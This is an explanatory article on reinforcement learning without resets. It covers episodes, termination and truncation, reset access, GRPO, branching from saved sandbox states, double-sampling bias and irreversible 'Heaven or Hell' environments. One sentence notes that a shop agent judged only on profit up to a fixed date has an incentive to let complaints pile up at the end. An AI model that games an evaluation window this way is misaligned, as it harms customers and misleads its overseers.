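# Learning without a reset: why irreversible, non-episodic environments are harder than simulated training

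## Episodes, resets and environments that have neither

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to score better later. Most of this training happens in episodes. The system attempts a task, the attempt ends, something resets the environment to a starting position, and the system tries again, thousands or millions of times. Games and physics simulators are very easy to reset, but most of the world isn't. If a robot drops a plate, the plate stays broken and the robot has to carry on from there.

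Two hypothetical learners illustrate the difference. One is a robot arm bolted to a table, which earns a point each time it sets a mug on a coaster. It can knock the mug onto the floor, out of its reach. The other is a software agent that runs one online shop for a year. Each day it sets prices, orders stock and answers customers, and its score is the day's profit. If it runs out of money, the shop closes, and if it ships faulty goods in March, buyers can still read the reviews in November.

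### The basic terms

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside its direct control is the *environment*. The environment includes the arm's motors, since the agent can send them commands but cannot control how they respond. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (for example, the positions of the mug and gripper), the agent chooses an *action*, and it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. One recorded run of a policy is a *rollout*.

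The agent's aim is a large *return*, meaning the total reward from now on. An unending stream of rewards could add up to infinity, so the usual formula shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

Here $G$ is the return from the present step onwards, $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's current action, $r_2$ is the reward for the next one, and so on without end. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it also makes the agent give little weight to distant rewards. If the shop's agent takes one step a day with γ at 0.99, a pound of profit on day 365 counts for less than three pence when the agent makes its first decision. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy.

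The standard mathematical model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends partly on how the designer describes the state. A single photograph of a sliding mug does not show its speed, so two identical photographs can be followed by different outcomes. Including speed in the description makes the assumption reasonable.

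Often the agent sees only part of the state. A box may hide the mug from the camera, and an agent running a shop cannot see what customers think of the shop. Researchers call this partial observability and model it with a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A good policy in a POMDP may need the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, because the latest observation alone is not enough.

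*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated reference policy. Suppose the best fixed pricing rule would have earned the shop £100,000 over the year, and the agent earned £80,000 while learning. Its regret against that rule is £20,000. Its regret would be smaller against a weaker rule, so a regret figure means very little without its reference policy.

### How an episode ends

An *episode* is one bounded attempt at a task, after which an outside intervention, the *reset*, returns the environment to a starting state. In software, a reset takes one function call. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library of the same name that gives training environments a standard interface. Its "reset" function puts the environment in an initial state, and the simulation then moves forward only when the "step" function carries out an action.

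Because the reset chooses each starting state independently of what came before, a disastrous attempt does not affect the next one. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, contrast these independent trials with the *continuing* setting, where the agent has one uninterrupted stream of experience. They also point out that ending an episode and resetting a robot's body are separate events, though most benchmarks combine them. In the Hopper benchmark, a simulated one-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot falls, tips backwards or reaches 1,000 steps, and the simulator immediately stands it upright at the origin. The simulator could also stand the robot up in mid-episode, or do so in a continuing task and treat the jump as an ordinary state transition.

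Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways an episode can end. *Termination* depends on the state, usually because the agent has succeeded or failed, for example by falling over. *Truncation* happens when a time limit runs out, for example at step 1,000. Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the task ends at the finish line, the agent loses nothing if its car is about to crash just beyond it. If the researchers only cut the episode off there, the agent should drive as though the race continued and accept a slightly slower time to stay on the road.

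Many algorithms update their estimate of a state's value by adding the reward just received, $r$, to the discounted estimate for the next state, $\gamma v(s')$. The second term should be dropped at a termination, because no future reward is possible, but kept at a truncation, because the task could have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested both treatments on Hopper in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that could see the remaining time, and treated the limit as a real ending, learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, and fell. An agent that kept the second term trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

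So short practice can teach a task that has no end. But hopping is a favourable case because the gait repeats, and 200 steps probably contain most of what the robot will ever encounter. The shop is a harder case because its conditions change between January and December.

The shop's year has an end date too, but it is not an episode, because the agent cannot start the same year again. The end date can still affect the agent's behaviour. If the owner judges it only on profit up to 31 December, it has an incentive to let complaints pile up in the last week.

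### Grades of reset access

Learners differ in how freely they can go back. The table runs from the strongest access to the weakest.

| Access | What the learner can do | Robot arm | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state | Ask what would follow any action in any state, visited or not | Only in a simulator, and only for physically possible poses | Not available |
| Visited states | Return to any state it has already been in | A simulator that saves checkpoints | Not available |
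| Start state | Return to the start and work forward from there | A simulator, or a person who lays the table again after each attempt | Not available |
| Occasional resets | Carry on until costly help arrives | A person who picks up the mug every few hours | Partial at best: the owner can refill the account but cannot erase reviews |
| None | Carry on | An arm running unattended | The normal case |

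Each grade of access can imitate the ones below it. For example, a learner that may return to any visited state can always choose to return to the start. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) formally define the upper grades in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. They call the strongest a *generative model*, in which the learner submits a state and an action and receives a sample of the next state and reward. This is hard to provide because, as Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, the learner would have to know which states exist, such as which combinations of position and velocity a robot arm can physically have.

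Returning only to visited states avoids this difficulty, since a state that has already occurred must be possible. A set-up that allows this is called a *local simulator*, and most simulators can do it just by saving the program's state. But according to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), almost all work on algorithm design has the learner run whole trajectories and ignores the extra information a simulator could give.

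The usual arrangement is the third grade, which researchers call *online access*. Yin and colleagues write that it mimics learning in the real world, which is partly true. The agent has to reach every state by acting, as it would in the real world, but it is returned to the start without having to find its own way back. Krishnamurthy and colleagues study a variant that gives the learner a spread of starting states that covers the environment well. This variant is hard to place in the ranking because it depends on somebody knowing beforehand where the useful states are.

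For the fourth grade Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, offer a convenient measure. At each step, let the environment follow its ordinary dynamics $p$ with probability 1 − ε, and jump to a draw from the starting distribution ρ with probability ε:

$$\tilde{p}(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(\cdot \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,\rho(\cdot)$$

A reset then occurs once every 1/ε steps on average. Standard benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means every few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues think a person could reasonably step in every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, which is roughly a thousand times less often. They also describe a version in which the agent can ask for help, each request uses up part of a fixed budget, and training stops when the budget runs out.

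*Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) studies the most restrictive setting, in which an agent in an unknown environment must follow "one continuous and uninterrupted chain of experience" without resets or a simulator.

### Four properties that can come apart

The shop is non-episodic, irreversible, history-dependent and very hard to simulate. These properties occur together so often that people discuss them as one. For example, *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists the ability to reset or revisit states alongside stationarity and ergodicity (roughly, the ability to get from any state to any other) as assumptions that rarely hold in deployed systems. That may well be true, but the four properties call for different remedies, and each can occur without the other three.

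A simulated lift in an office building is non-episodic because it never stops serving calls and nobody resets it. The lift can always reach every floor from any other, a controller needs to know only the lift's position and the waiting calls, and a short program can reproduce the whole system. If a learner runs the lift badly for a week, only that week of good service is lost.

An environment is *irreversible* when some action leads to a state from which no sequence of actions leads back. Physical machines are often like this. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) warn in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. A toy problem from Pardo and colleagues is irreversible but still has episodes and resets. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of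 1. It cannot leave B until the episode ends and the environment resets, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step there. If an episode lasts ten steps, jumping at once scores −8, while jumping on the last step scores 1. A few lines of code can simulate the problem, and the agent needs no memory if its state includes the time remaining.

A simulated door with a keypad illustrates history dependence. The door opens when the last four digits pressed match a code, but the display shows only the latest digit. Pressing 7 sometimes opens the door and sometimes does nothing, depending on the three earlier presses. Wrong presses do no lasting harm, and the door locks again for the next attempt. A designer could restore the Markov assumption by adding those three digits to the state. In harder cases, no short summary of the past is enough, so some researchers use a *history process*, a model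 in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. Behdin and colleagues note that this model covers both episodic and continuing settings, so dependence on the past does not imply a lack of episodes.

The last property is the hardest to isolate. An environment is *simulable* when it is practical to build a copy accurate enough for an agent to practise in. The code-completion system Cursor Tab comes close to lacking only this property. It suggests an edit, the developer accepts or ignores it, and the training objective scores that single step, so each suggestion is a complete attempt. A poor suggestion takes the developer only a moment to dismiss. But a simulated developer would have to predict what the real one was about to write, so the system learns from live users, handling more than 400 million requests a day according to Behdin and colleagues. Cursor Tab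 isolates the property only over short periods, however. Behdin and colleagues also describe drifting preferences and changing code libraries, and think it likely that the system's own suggestions alter what its users do next.

The robot arm is an intermediate case. When it runs unattended overnight, its environment is non-episodic. The environment is irreversible only when an object falls off the table, and then only until a person comes in to put it back. Camera images and joint readings are close enough to a full state for many purposes, and physics engines simulate the scene tolerably well. But Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* that a simulation never exactly matches the world, and that building a new one for every task and room can become prohibitively expensive.

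### Where the concern came from

Reinforcement learning textbooks separate episodic tasks, such as plays of a game, from continuing tasks, which have no end, such as controlling an industrial process or running a robot with a long working life. Theory for continuing tasks first covered environments where the agent can see the full state. Even-Dar and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh with a 1998 algorithm that reaches near-optimal reward in these environments in polynomial time. For partially observable environments, Even-Dar and colleagues found that most existing learning methods assumed either a goal state or a reset button. Their 2005 method needs neither and uses a sequence of ordinary actions as an approximate reset.

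For robotics researchers the problem was more practical, because someone had to put the objects back between attempts. In 2020 Gupta and colleagues listed a reset mechanism, a full reading of the state and a ready-made reward as three things that simulators supply and the real world does not. A year later Sharma and colleagues noted that people and animals learn in a continual, non-episodic world, while the common benchmarks are episodic. They built a set of simulated robot tasks with rare resets to measure the difference.

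Bowling and Elelimy (2025) go further in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, counting episodic benchmarks and the MDP among four foundations of the field that work against agents meant to keep learning. Behdin and colleagues criticise *train-then-fix*, the practice of training a policy first and freezing it when it goes into use. They concede that it has a strong record, including the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They explain that in each case the environment was stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or the policy was used too briefly or too locally for the world to drift far from the training data. The table arm might sometimes meet one of those conditions, but the shop meets none.

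## What a reset does for a learner

A reset limits how much time a failure can waste and lets the learner try the same problem again and compare the results. If the learner can also return to the middle of an attempt, it can test other choices from that point and practise in situations it rarely reaches from the start. Separating these benefits is useful because a learner without resets may find a substitute for one but not another.

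### Cutting a bad attempt short

Suppose the robot arm knocks its mug out of reach at step 200. If the environment resets every 1,000 steps, the arm wastes 800 steps. If a person comes by to put the mug back only every 100,000 steps, the arm wastes 99,800 and learns very little from them, because they all show the same empty table. If nobody ever comes, the arm is in a *trap*, a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it does permanently worse.

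A reset also ends attempts that have not failed but are making no progress. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, measured how much this helps. In their main experiment, an agent moves around a 120-by-120 grid and earns a reward only at a goal 40 moves from its start. Before each move, the experimenters send it back to the start with a small fixed probability, and it keeps everything it has learned. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated return for every pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

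With moderate reset rates, the agent found the goal more often, because it spent less time in distant corners, and it learned more from each visit to the goal. At first, only the squares beside the goal acquire a value, which then spreads backwards as the agent passes through neighbouring squares. Resets remove long, winding routes, so the value reaches the start in fewer visits. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues applied the same resets to a random walker that learned nothing. Resets sped up learning more than they sped up the walker's search. Better exploration cannot explain the difference, because the learner also moved at random during training.

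Resets did not always help. On a smaller, 60-by-60 grid, they slowed both the walker and the learner, probably because the walls already kept the agent fairly close to the goal. In the MountainCar benchmark, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version, moderately frequent resets sped up a neural-network learner when the valley was deep and the only reward was at the top, but very frequent resets interrupted the car before it could build momentum. When the valley was shallower, the car reliably got out and resets did not help. They also did not help when the agent lost a point at every step, which gave it feedback long before it reached the goal.

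Like a reset, discounting makes the agent give less weight to distant outcomes, but it changes which policy is best. Zhou and colleagues showed this on a grid where the short route to the goal runs along a cliff and wind occasionally blows the agent off. With the discount factor γ at 0.5, a reward twenty steps away counts for about a millionth of its value, so the best policy takes a long detour to stay clear of the edge. With γ at 0.99, the best policy takes the shorter, riskier route. Changing γ did not speed up learning either.

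The resets did not change the best policy because the agent never updated its estimates from the jump back to the start. Each state kept its original value, and the resets changed only how often the agent visited it. If the agent had treated the jumps as ordinary moves, distant rewards would have counted for less, since a reset might have come before the agent reached them. The argument also depends on the table having a separate entry for every state and action. In a neural network, states share parameters, so visiting some states more often can shift the estimates for others.

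### Comparing attempts from the same start

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the common way to train language-model agents, depends on running one task several times from the same starting state. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The trainer gives the agent the same broken program eight times. The agent behaves differently each time because it samples its words at random, and a test suite awards 1 for a working fix and 0 for anything else. GRPO then gives attempt $i$ an *advantage*:

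$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the change depends on the size of the advantage.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

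The group mean estimates how well the agent usually does on this task, and the estimate is fair only if the agent faced the same task in every attempt. The shop's agent cannot run the same Tuesday eight times. It could compare eight different Tuesdays, but then it would mix up the effect of its own prices with the effect of a school holiday or a rival's sale.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The same thing happens with only one attempt, because a single reward is its own mean. GRPO therefore can't learn from one unrepeatable run, although other methods can. Hard tasks often produce groups in which every attempt fails. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight about two-thirds of the time, and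 one with a 1% chance does so 92% of the time.

Attempts from the same start can still score differently by chance. If a grader wrongly fails correct work 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it fails some but not all of a group of eight correct attempts. If it fails just one, the update discourages that attempt even though it was correct. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates that the failed attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35.

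Sakib fixes this by giving every attempt in a group the same luck. The simulator ties each fault to an event, such as the second time an agent looks up a particular order. Two attempts that reach the same event meet the same fault, even if they took different actions on the way. In the grading example, the grader now fails all eight attempts or none, so the group produces no false signal. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ be the part of the variation in reward that comes from the environment's luck and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ the rest. The difference between two rewards has a variance of $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ with separate luck and only $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ with shared luck.

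Cleaner comparisons did not clearly lead to faster learning. Sakib trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office where a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong. Its final success rate was 66.8% with shared luck and 61.8% with separate luck. But the gains ranged from 1.0 to 10.2 points across only three pairs of training runs, and the learning curves missed the target Sakib had registered in advance. When the errors were in the grading instead, the learning curves with shared and separate luck were almost the same.

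Shared luck also has a drawback, because one bad run of faults can make every attempt in a group fail. In more than half of the shared-luck groups, all attempts received the same reward, compared with about 13% of the other groups. Sakib constructs a small example in which sharing luck makes the rewards easier to compare but more than doubles the variance of the resulting update. The method also requires control over the environment's randomness, and a person who puts the mug back on the table still cannot make the arm slip the same way twice.

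### Going back to the middle of an attempt

GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent takes forty sensible steps and then one bad one, training discourages all forty-one. Working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. A learner that can return to a particular step can do this directly by continuing from that step several times, because any difference in the results must come from what happened afterwards.

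When a language model reasons through a maths problem, its state is the text so far, so returning to an earlier step is easy. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which step of a failed attempt to return to. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model to find its own first mistake and returns to the point just before it. The model then writes four new continuations, and training compares them with one another and updates the model only on the new text. Another four attempts start from the beginning as usual, so the total is still eight.

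Samanta and colleagues also calculated how much a learner could gain by resetting to well-chosen steps. They call a state improvable if some action there would beat the current policy by at least a fixed margin, and write $p$ for the share of visited states that are improvable. A random reset lands on an improvable state with probability $p$, so the average benefit of a better action is multiplied by $p$. The number of samples needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. Always resetting to improvable states would therefore cut the samples needed by a factor of $1/p^2$, and raise the guaranteed improvement from each update roughly in proportion to $1/p$. If one state in ten is improvable, the learner would need a hundredth as many samples. However, the result covers only a single update, and a model looking for its own mistakes does not identify improvable states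 perfectly.

In practice, the choice of step mattered. Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad maths problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. SRPO had the best score on seven sets with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B, while the researchers judged RRPO comparable to GRPO. Surprisingly, the gains were mostly in subjects other than maths. On olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. On physics, it scored 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, although the latter had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs.

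In a coding test, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster. The test used the same problems for training and evaluation, with different checks on the answers, so it measures how fast the model learned those problems, not how well it would do on new ones. About half the time, the model chose to go back to a step at or before the first mistake, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. From those steps, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the model didn't go back far enough and kept the mistake.

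Resets to intermediate steps can also help an agent learn from groups in which every attempt failed. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as a teacher. The method restores a state near the end of one failed attempt and lets the teacher try to finish the task. If the teacher fails, it tries again from earlier states. Once the teacher succeeds, the method restores states along the teacher's route to find the earliest one from which the original agent, the student, can finish unaided. The student then learns from the teacher's short stretch before that state and from its own successful ending.

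On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, a small student succeeded on 94.79% of tasks after this training, against 59.38% after GRPO. Giving GRPO more attempts from the start of each task raised its score to only 64.32%. Letting the teacher finish every rescued task gave 86.98%, so handing control back early seems to help. But GraphGPO, a rival method that gets more detailed feedback from ordinary attempts, reached 92.71%, so restoring states is not the only way to score about that high. On WebShop, a simulated online store where agents look for products, this training reached 77.34%, against 71.62% for GRPO.

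### Getting back to places that are hard to reach

Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it makes 30 two-way choices correctly in a row, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. Choosing at random, it would need about a billion attempts. If it could save its position after the first 15 choices and restart from there, it would need about 33,000 attempts to reach that point and another 33,000 to finish.

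The best-known use of this idea is *Go-Explore*, a method for video games in which rewards are very far apart. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an agent that picks a state from an archive of interestingly different ones, returns to it without trying anything new on the way, and then explores. A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), names two problems that the archive addresses. *Detachment* happens when an agent loses track of a promising area, for example because it found a better reward elsewhere and stopped visiting. *Derailment* happens when random exploration pushes the agent off the path back to an earlier state. Go-Explore set a record on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin, and as of 2024 no agent without this kind of access had matched it.

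Researchers now apply the same idea to software agents, which work in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that a program can copy. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes sandboxes from environments in general by the ability to save and restore them. A restore has to include the sandbox's files as well as the conversation. If an agent has installed a package and edited six files, a copy of the agent that gets only the conversation will have a record of changes that are missing from its sandbox.

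Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, save the sandbox's files and the agent's conversation together after every turn. When the attempts at a task fail, the same model reads the test results, picks a point to return to and writes the next step. For training, each group of eight contains two attempts from the start and three branches from each. Liu and colleagues compared this with GRPO on three sets of long coding tasks:

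| Tasks solved | Before training | After GRPO | After SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

SPROUT scored an average of 13.9 points higher than GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time because the agent did not have to repeat its early work. Some of that lead comes from GRPO being a weak baseline, since it left the model worse than before on two of the three sets. On DeepSWE, SPROUT improved on the untrained model by only 3.5 points.

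Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, got the opposite result. They gave an agent a fixed budget on five coding tasks and ran each task five times. Starting afresh after a failure succeeded in 17 of the 25 runs, while returning to saved states succeeded in 6. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they used, which makes this unfavorable result more credible. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Graviet and Shah tested search at the time of use and did not train the model. The studies also differed in how agents went back. In Graviet and Shah's system, a new agent took over the restored machine without the old agent's conversation, and in one case it used 190,000 tokens (words or word fragments) where a fresh attempt needed about 90,000. The system chose which states to save based on simple signs of activity, such as file edits,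 and some of those states contained plausible but wrong code that the new agent kept patching.

Snapshots did much better when the useful progress was hard to recreate. Graviet and Shah built a task around a database stored outside the code repository. Restoring the whole machine led to a solution in four of five runs, while restoring only the code or starting again led to none. Overall, they conclude that restoring a state and choosing a good one are separate problems, and that snapshots solve only the first.

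A snapshot also restores only the machine it was taken from. If the shop's agent emails a customer and someone then restores the agent's computer from a snapshot taken before the email, the agent loses its record of the email, but the customer still has the email.

### Seeing what else could have happened

Even a state that is easy to reach can be worth revisiting, because one visit shows only one of the possible outcomes. This limitation causes a persistent problem for methods that learn values.

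A correct estimate of an action's return equals the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The difference between an estimate and this sum is the *Bellman error*, and an obvious way to train is to minimize its square. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, and ignore discounting. The correct estimate is 0.5, and its Bellman error is zero. But a learner that takes the action once sees only one next state, so it calculates either (0.5 − 0)² or (0.5 − 1)², both of which are 0.25. The correct estimate therefore looks wrong every time, and collecting more single samples doesn't help because their average is still 0.25.

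The general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q - Y)^2\right] = (q - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

where $q$ is the estimate and $Y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of whichever next state occurs. The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error that the learner wants. The second is an unwanted extra, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the double-sampling bias.

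The extra variance would do no harm if it were constant, but the learner is usually estimating the values of the next states too, and it can shrink the variance by making those estimates more alike. Suppose the first state leads to one of two equally likely states, one ending with a reward of 1 and the other with nothing. The true values are 0.5 for the first state and 1 and 0 for the next two, giving a total squared error of 0.25 per run. The false values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 give a squared error of 0.0625 at each of the two steps, or 0.125 in total, so a learner that minimises this total will choose the false values.

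Two independent samples remove the bias. The learner takes the action twice from the same state, gets $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and multiplies $(q - Y_1)$ by $(q - Y_2)$ instead of squaring one of them. With $q$ at 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the outcomes match and −0.25 when they differ. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is zero, which is the correct value.

The second sample is easy to get in a simulator but often impossible to get elsewhere. In a large environment the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that a log of past experience can't supply the missing sample. In *Borrowing From the Future*, Zhu and Ying (2019) offer a partial substitute that uses the randomness in later steps. It comes close to the unbiased method when the environment behaves similarly in neighbouring states. It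 might therefore suit a smoothly moving robot arm, but it would fail at the edge of the table, where neighbouring states behave very differently.

Restoring a simulator does not automatically give an independent sample. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which trains agents by branching from saved states, restores the Atari emulator's random-number generator along with the game, so repeating an action would produce the same result. This is useful for comparing different actions under the same random numbers, as in Sakib's experiment, but removing the double-sampling bias requires fresh ones.

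Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin show in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* how much a learner can gain from fresh samples. Their algorithm, SimGolf, plays an episode, then uses a local simulator to return many times to each state it visited and repeat the action it took there. It averages the results and discards any candidate value function that disagrees too much with these averages. For the next episode, it follows the most optimistic candidate left, so the episode either goes well or shows that the candidate was wrong.

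SimGolf requires that the correct value function be among the candidates and that the environment have low *coverability*, which roughly means that a single fixed spread of states and actions covers wherever any policy would go. Earlier methods for such environments dealt with the double-sampling problem by making a much stronger assumption, called Bellman completeness, which is hard for a neural network to satisfy. It requires that when the learner uses any candidate, right or wrong, to work out the values one step earlier, the result is also among the candidates.

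With a local simulator, the number of samples SimGolf needs grows only polynomially with episode length and coverability, and with the inverse fourth power of the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes up to sixteen times as many samples. As a result, a learner can handle observations full of changing detail that it cannot influence, such as traffic outside a robot's window, in cases where no earlier method had a guarantee. The finished policy runs without the simulator.

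These guarantees bound the number of samples but not the computing time, and SimGolf would take far too long to run on a realistic problem. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm, RVFS, but it needs stronger assumptions. They conjecture that without a local simulator, SimGolf's two conditions would not be enough for any method to learn from a polynomial number of episodes. If they are right, a learner that can return to earlier states can solve some problems with a manageable number of samples that a learner that must always start again from the beginning cannot.

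## Finding out whether mistakes can be undone

Even without resets, an agent can return to an earlier state if some sequence of actions leads back to it. For example, the robot arm can push its mug into a far corner of the table and then out again. So before choosing a learning method, a designer needs to know which states the agent can reach from which others, and how long it takes to get there. This determines which guarantees from learning theory apply, and for some environments there are none.

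### What the agent can reach from where

Researchers sort MDPs with a finite number of states into classes. An MDP is *ergodic* if every policy keeps visiting every state. It is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. It is *weakly communicating* if this holds within a core set of states and the agent eventually leaves any other states for good, whatever it does. The widest class is *multichain*. Lee and Ryu (2026) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that it contains every weakly communicating MDP as well as those with regions that the agent can enter but never leave.

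Small changes to the arm or the shop can move it from one class to another:

| Class | Robot arm | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | A rim surrounds the table, which shakes so hard that the mug ends up everywhere, whatever the arm does | No realistic case: an agent that never reorders stock never sees full shelves again |
| Communicating | A rim surrounds a steady table | The owner covers every loss, and customers eventually forget bad service |
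| Weakly communicating | The same, but the mug starts on a tilted tray, soon slides off and cannot go back | The same, but the shop opens with a burst of publicity that fades and never returns |
| Multichain only | The table has an open edge | The shop closes for good when its money runs out |

The word "ergodic" causes confusion because some authors use it for the communicating class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use it this way in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and point out that much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity in this sense, and so assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake.

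The class also depends on how the designer describes the state. The shop never returns to exactly the same state, because the date moves on and the reviews pile up. The classes are therefore only usable if the designer leaves out differences that no longer matter, such as a three-year-old review that nobody reads. If the designer leaves out something that does matter, a permanent change will look reversible in the model.

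An agent can't safely learn from experience alone whether a mistake can be undone. If the arm hasn't escaped some state after 10,000 steps, it may be in a trap, or it may need 20,000. And until the arm has tried an action, it has no direct evidence of where that action leads.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version of this difficulty "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, left and right, and has tried neither. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot tell from observation which is which before it acts.

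Suppose the learner goes left with probability $p$. The two possible worlds look identical until it chooses, so $p$ is the same in both. Over $T$ steps the best policy earns $T$, and the learner's expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ if left is Heaven,} \qquad p\,T \ \text{ if right is Heaven.}$$

These losses add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. A learner that tosses a coin loses $T/2$ on average in each world. One that always goes left loses nothing in one world and $T$ in the other. The first step reveals which world the learner is in, but by then the learner can no longer use that information.

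If the environment resets every 100 steps, the learner can go left in the first episode and, if that earns nothing, go right in all the others. It loses at most 100 points, from that first episode, however long it runs. Without resets, a learner's expected loss over a million steps is at least 500,000 points in one of the two worlds.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, traces this example to Marcus Hutter and concludes that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than $T$ in every environment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with a similar pair of worlds and adds that a learner needs prior knowledge of its environment to avoid the problem. Partial knowledge reduces the loss but does not stop it from growing. If left leads to Heaven with probability 9/10, a learner that goes left still loses $T/10$ on average.

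A safe alternative doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the shop earns a steady 0.5 a day, and a new supplier offers an exclusive contract that will either double this forever or ruin the business. If the agent signs after $k$ days, it loses $0.5k$ by waiting if the contract is good, and $0.5(T-k)$ by signing if it is bad. These losses add up to $T/2$ for every $k$, including $k = T$, which means never signing. So in one of the two cases the agent loses at least $T/4$ on average, however long it waits.

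### The cost of a slow return

In many environments a mistake is neither permanent nor quick to undo. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the *diameter*, the longest expected travel time between any two states, using the fastest policy for each pair:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \ \min_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\tau(s' \mid s, \pi)\right]$$

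Here $\tau(s' \mid s, \pi)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to first reach state $s'$ from state $s$. On a table with a rim, the diameter might be 100 steps. If the table has an open edge and a fallen mug stays on the floor for 10,000 steps on average before a person picks it up, the diameter is at least 10,000. Occasional resets therefore make the environment communicating, but the agent has to wait for them.

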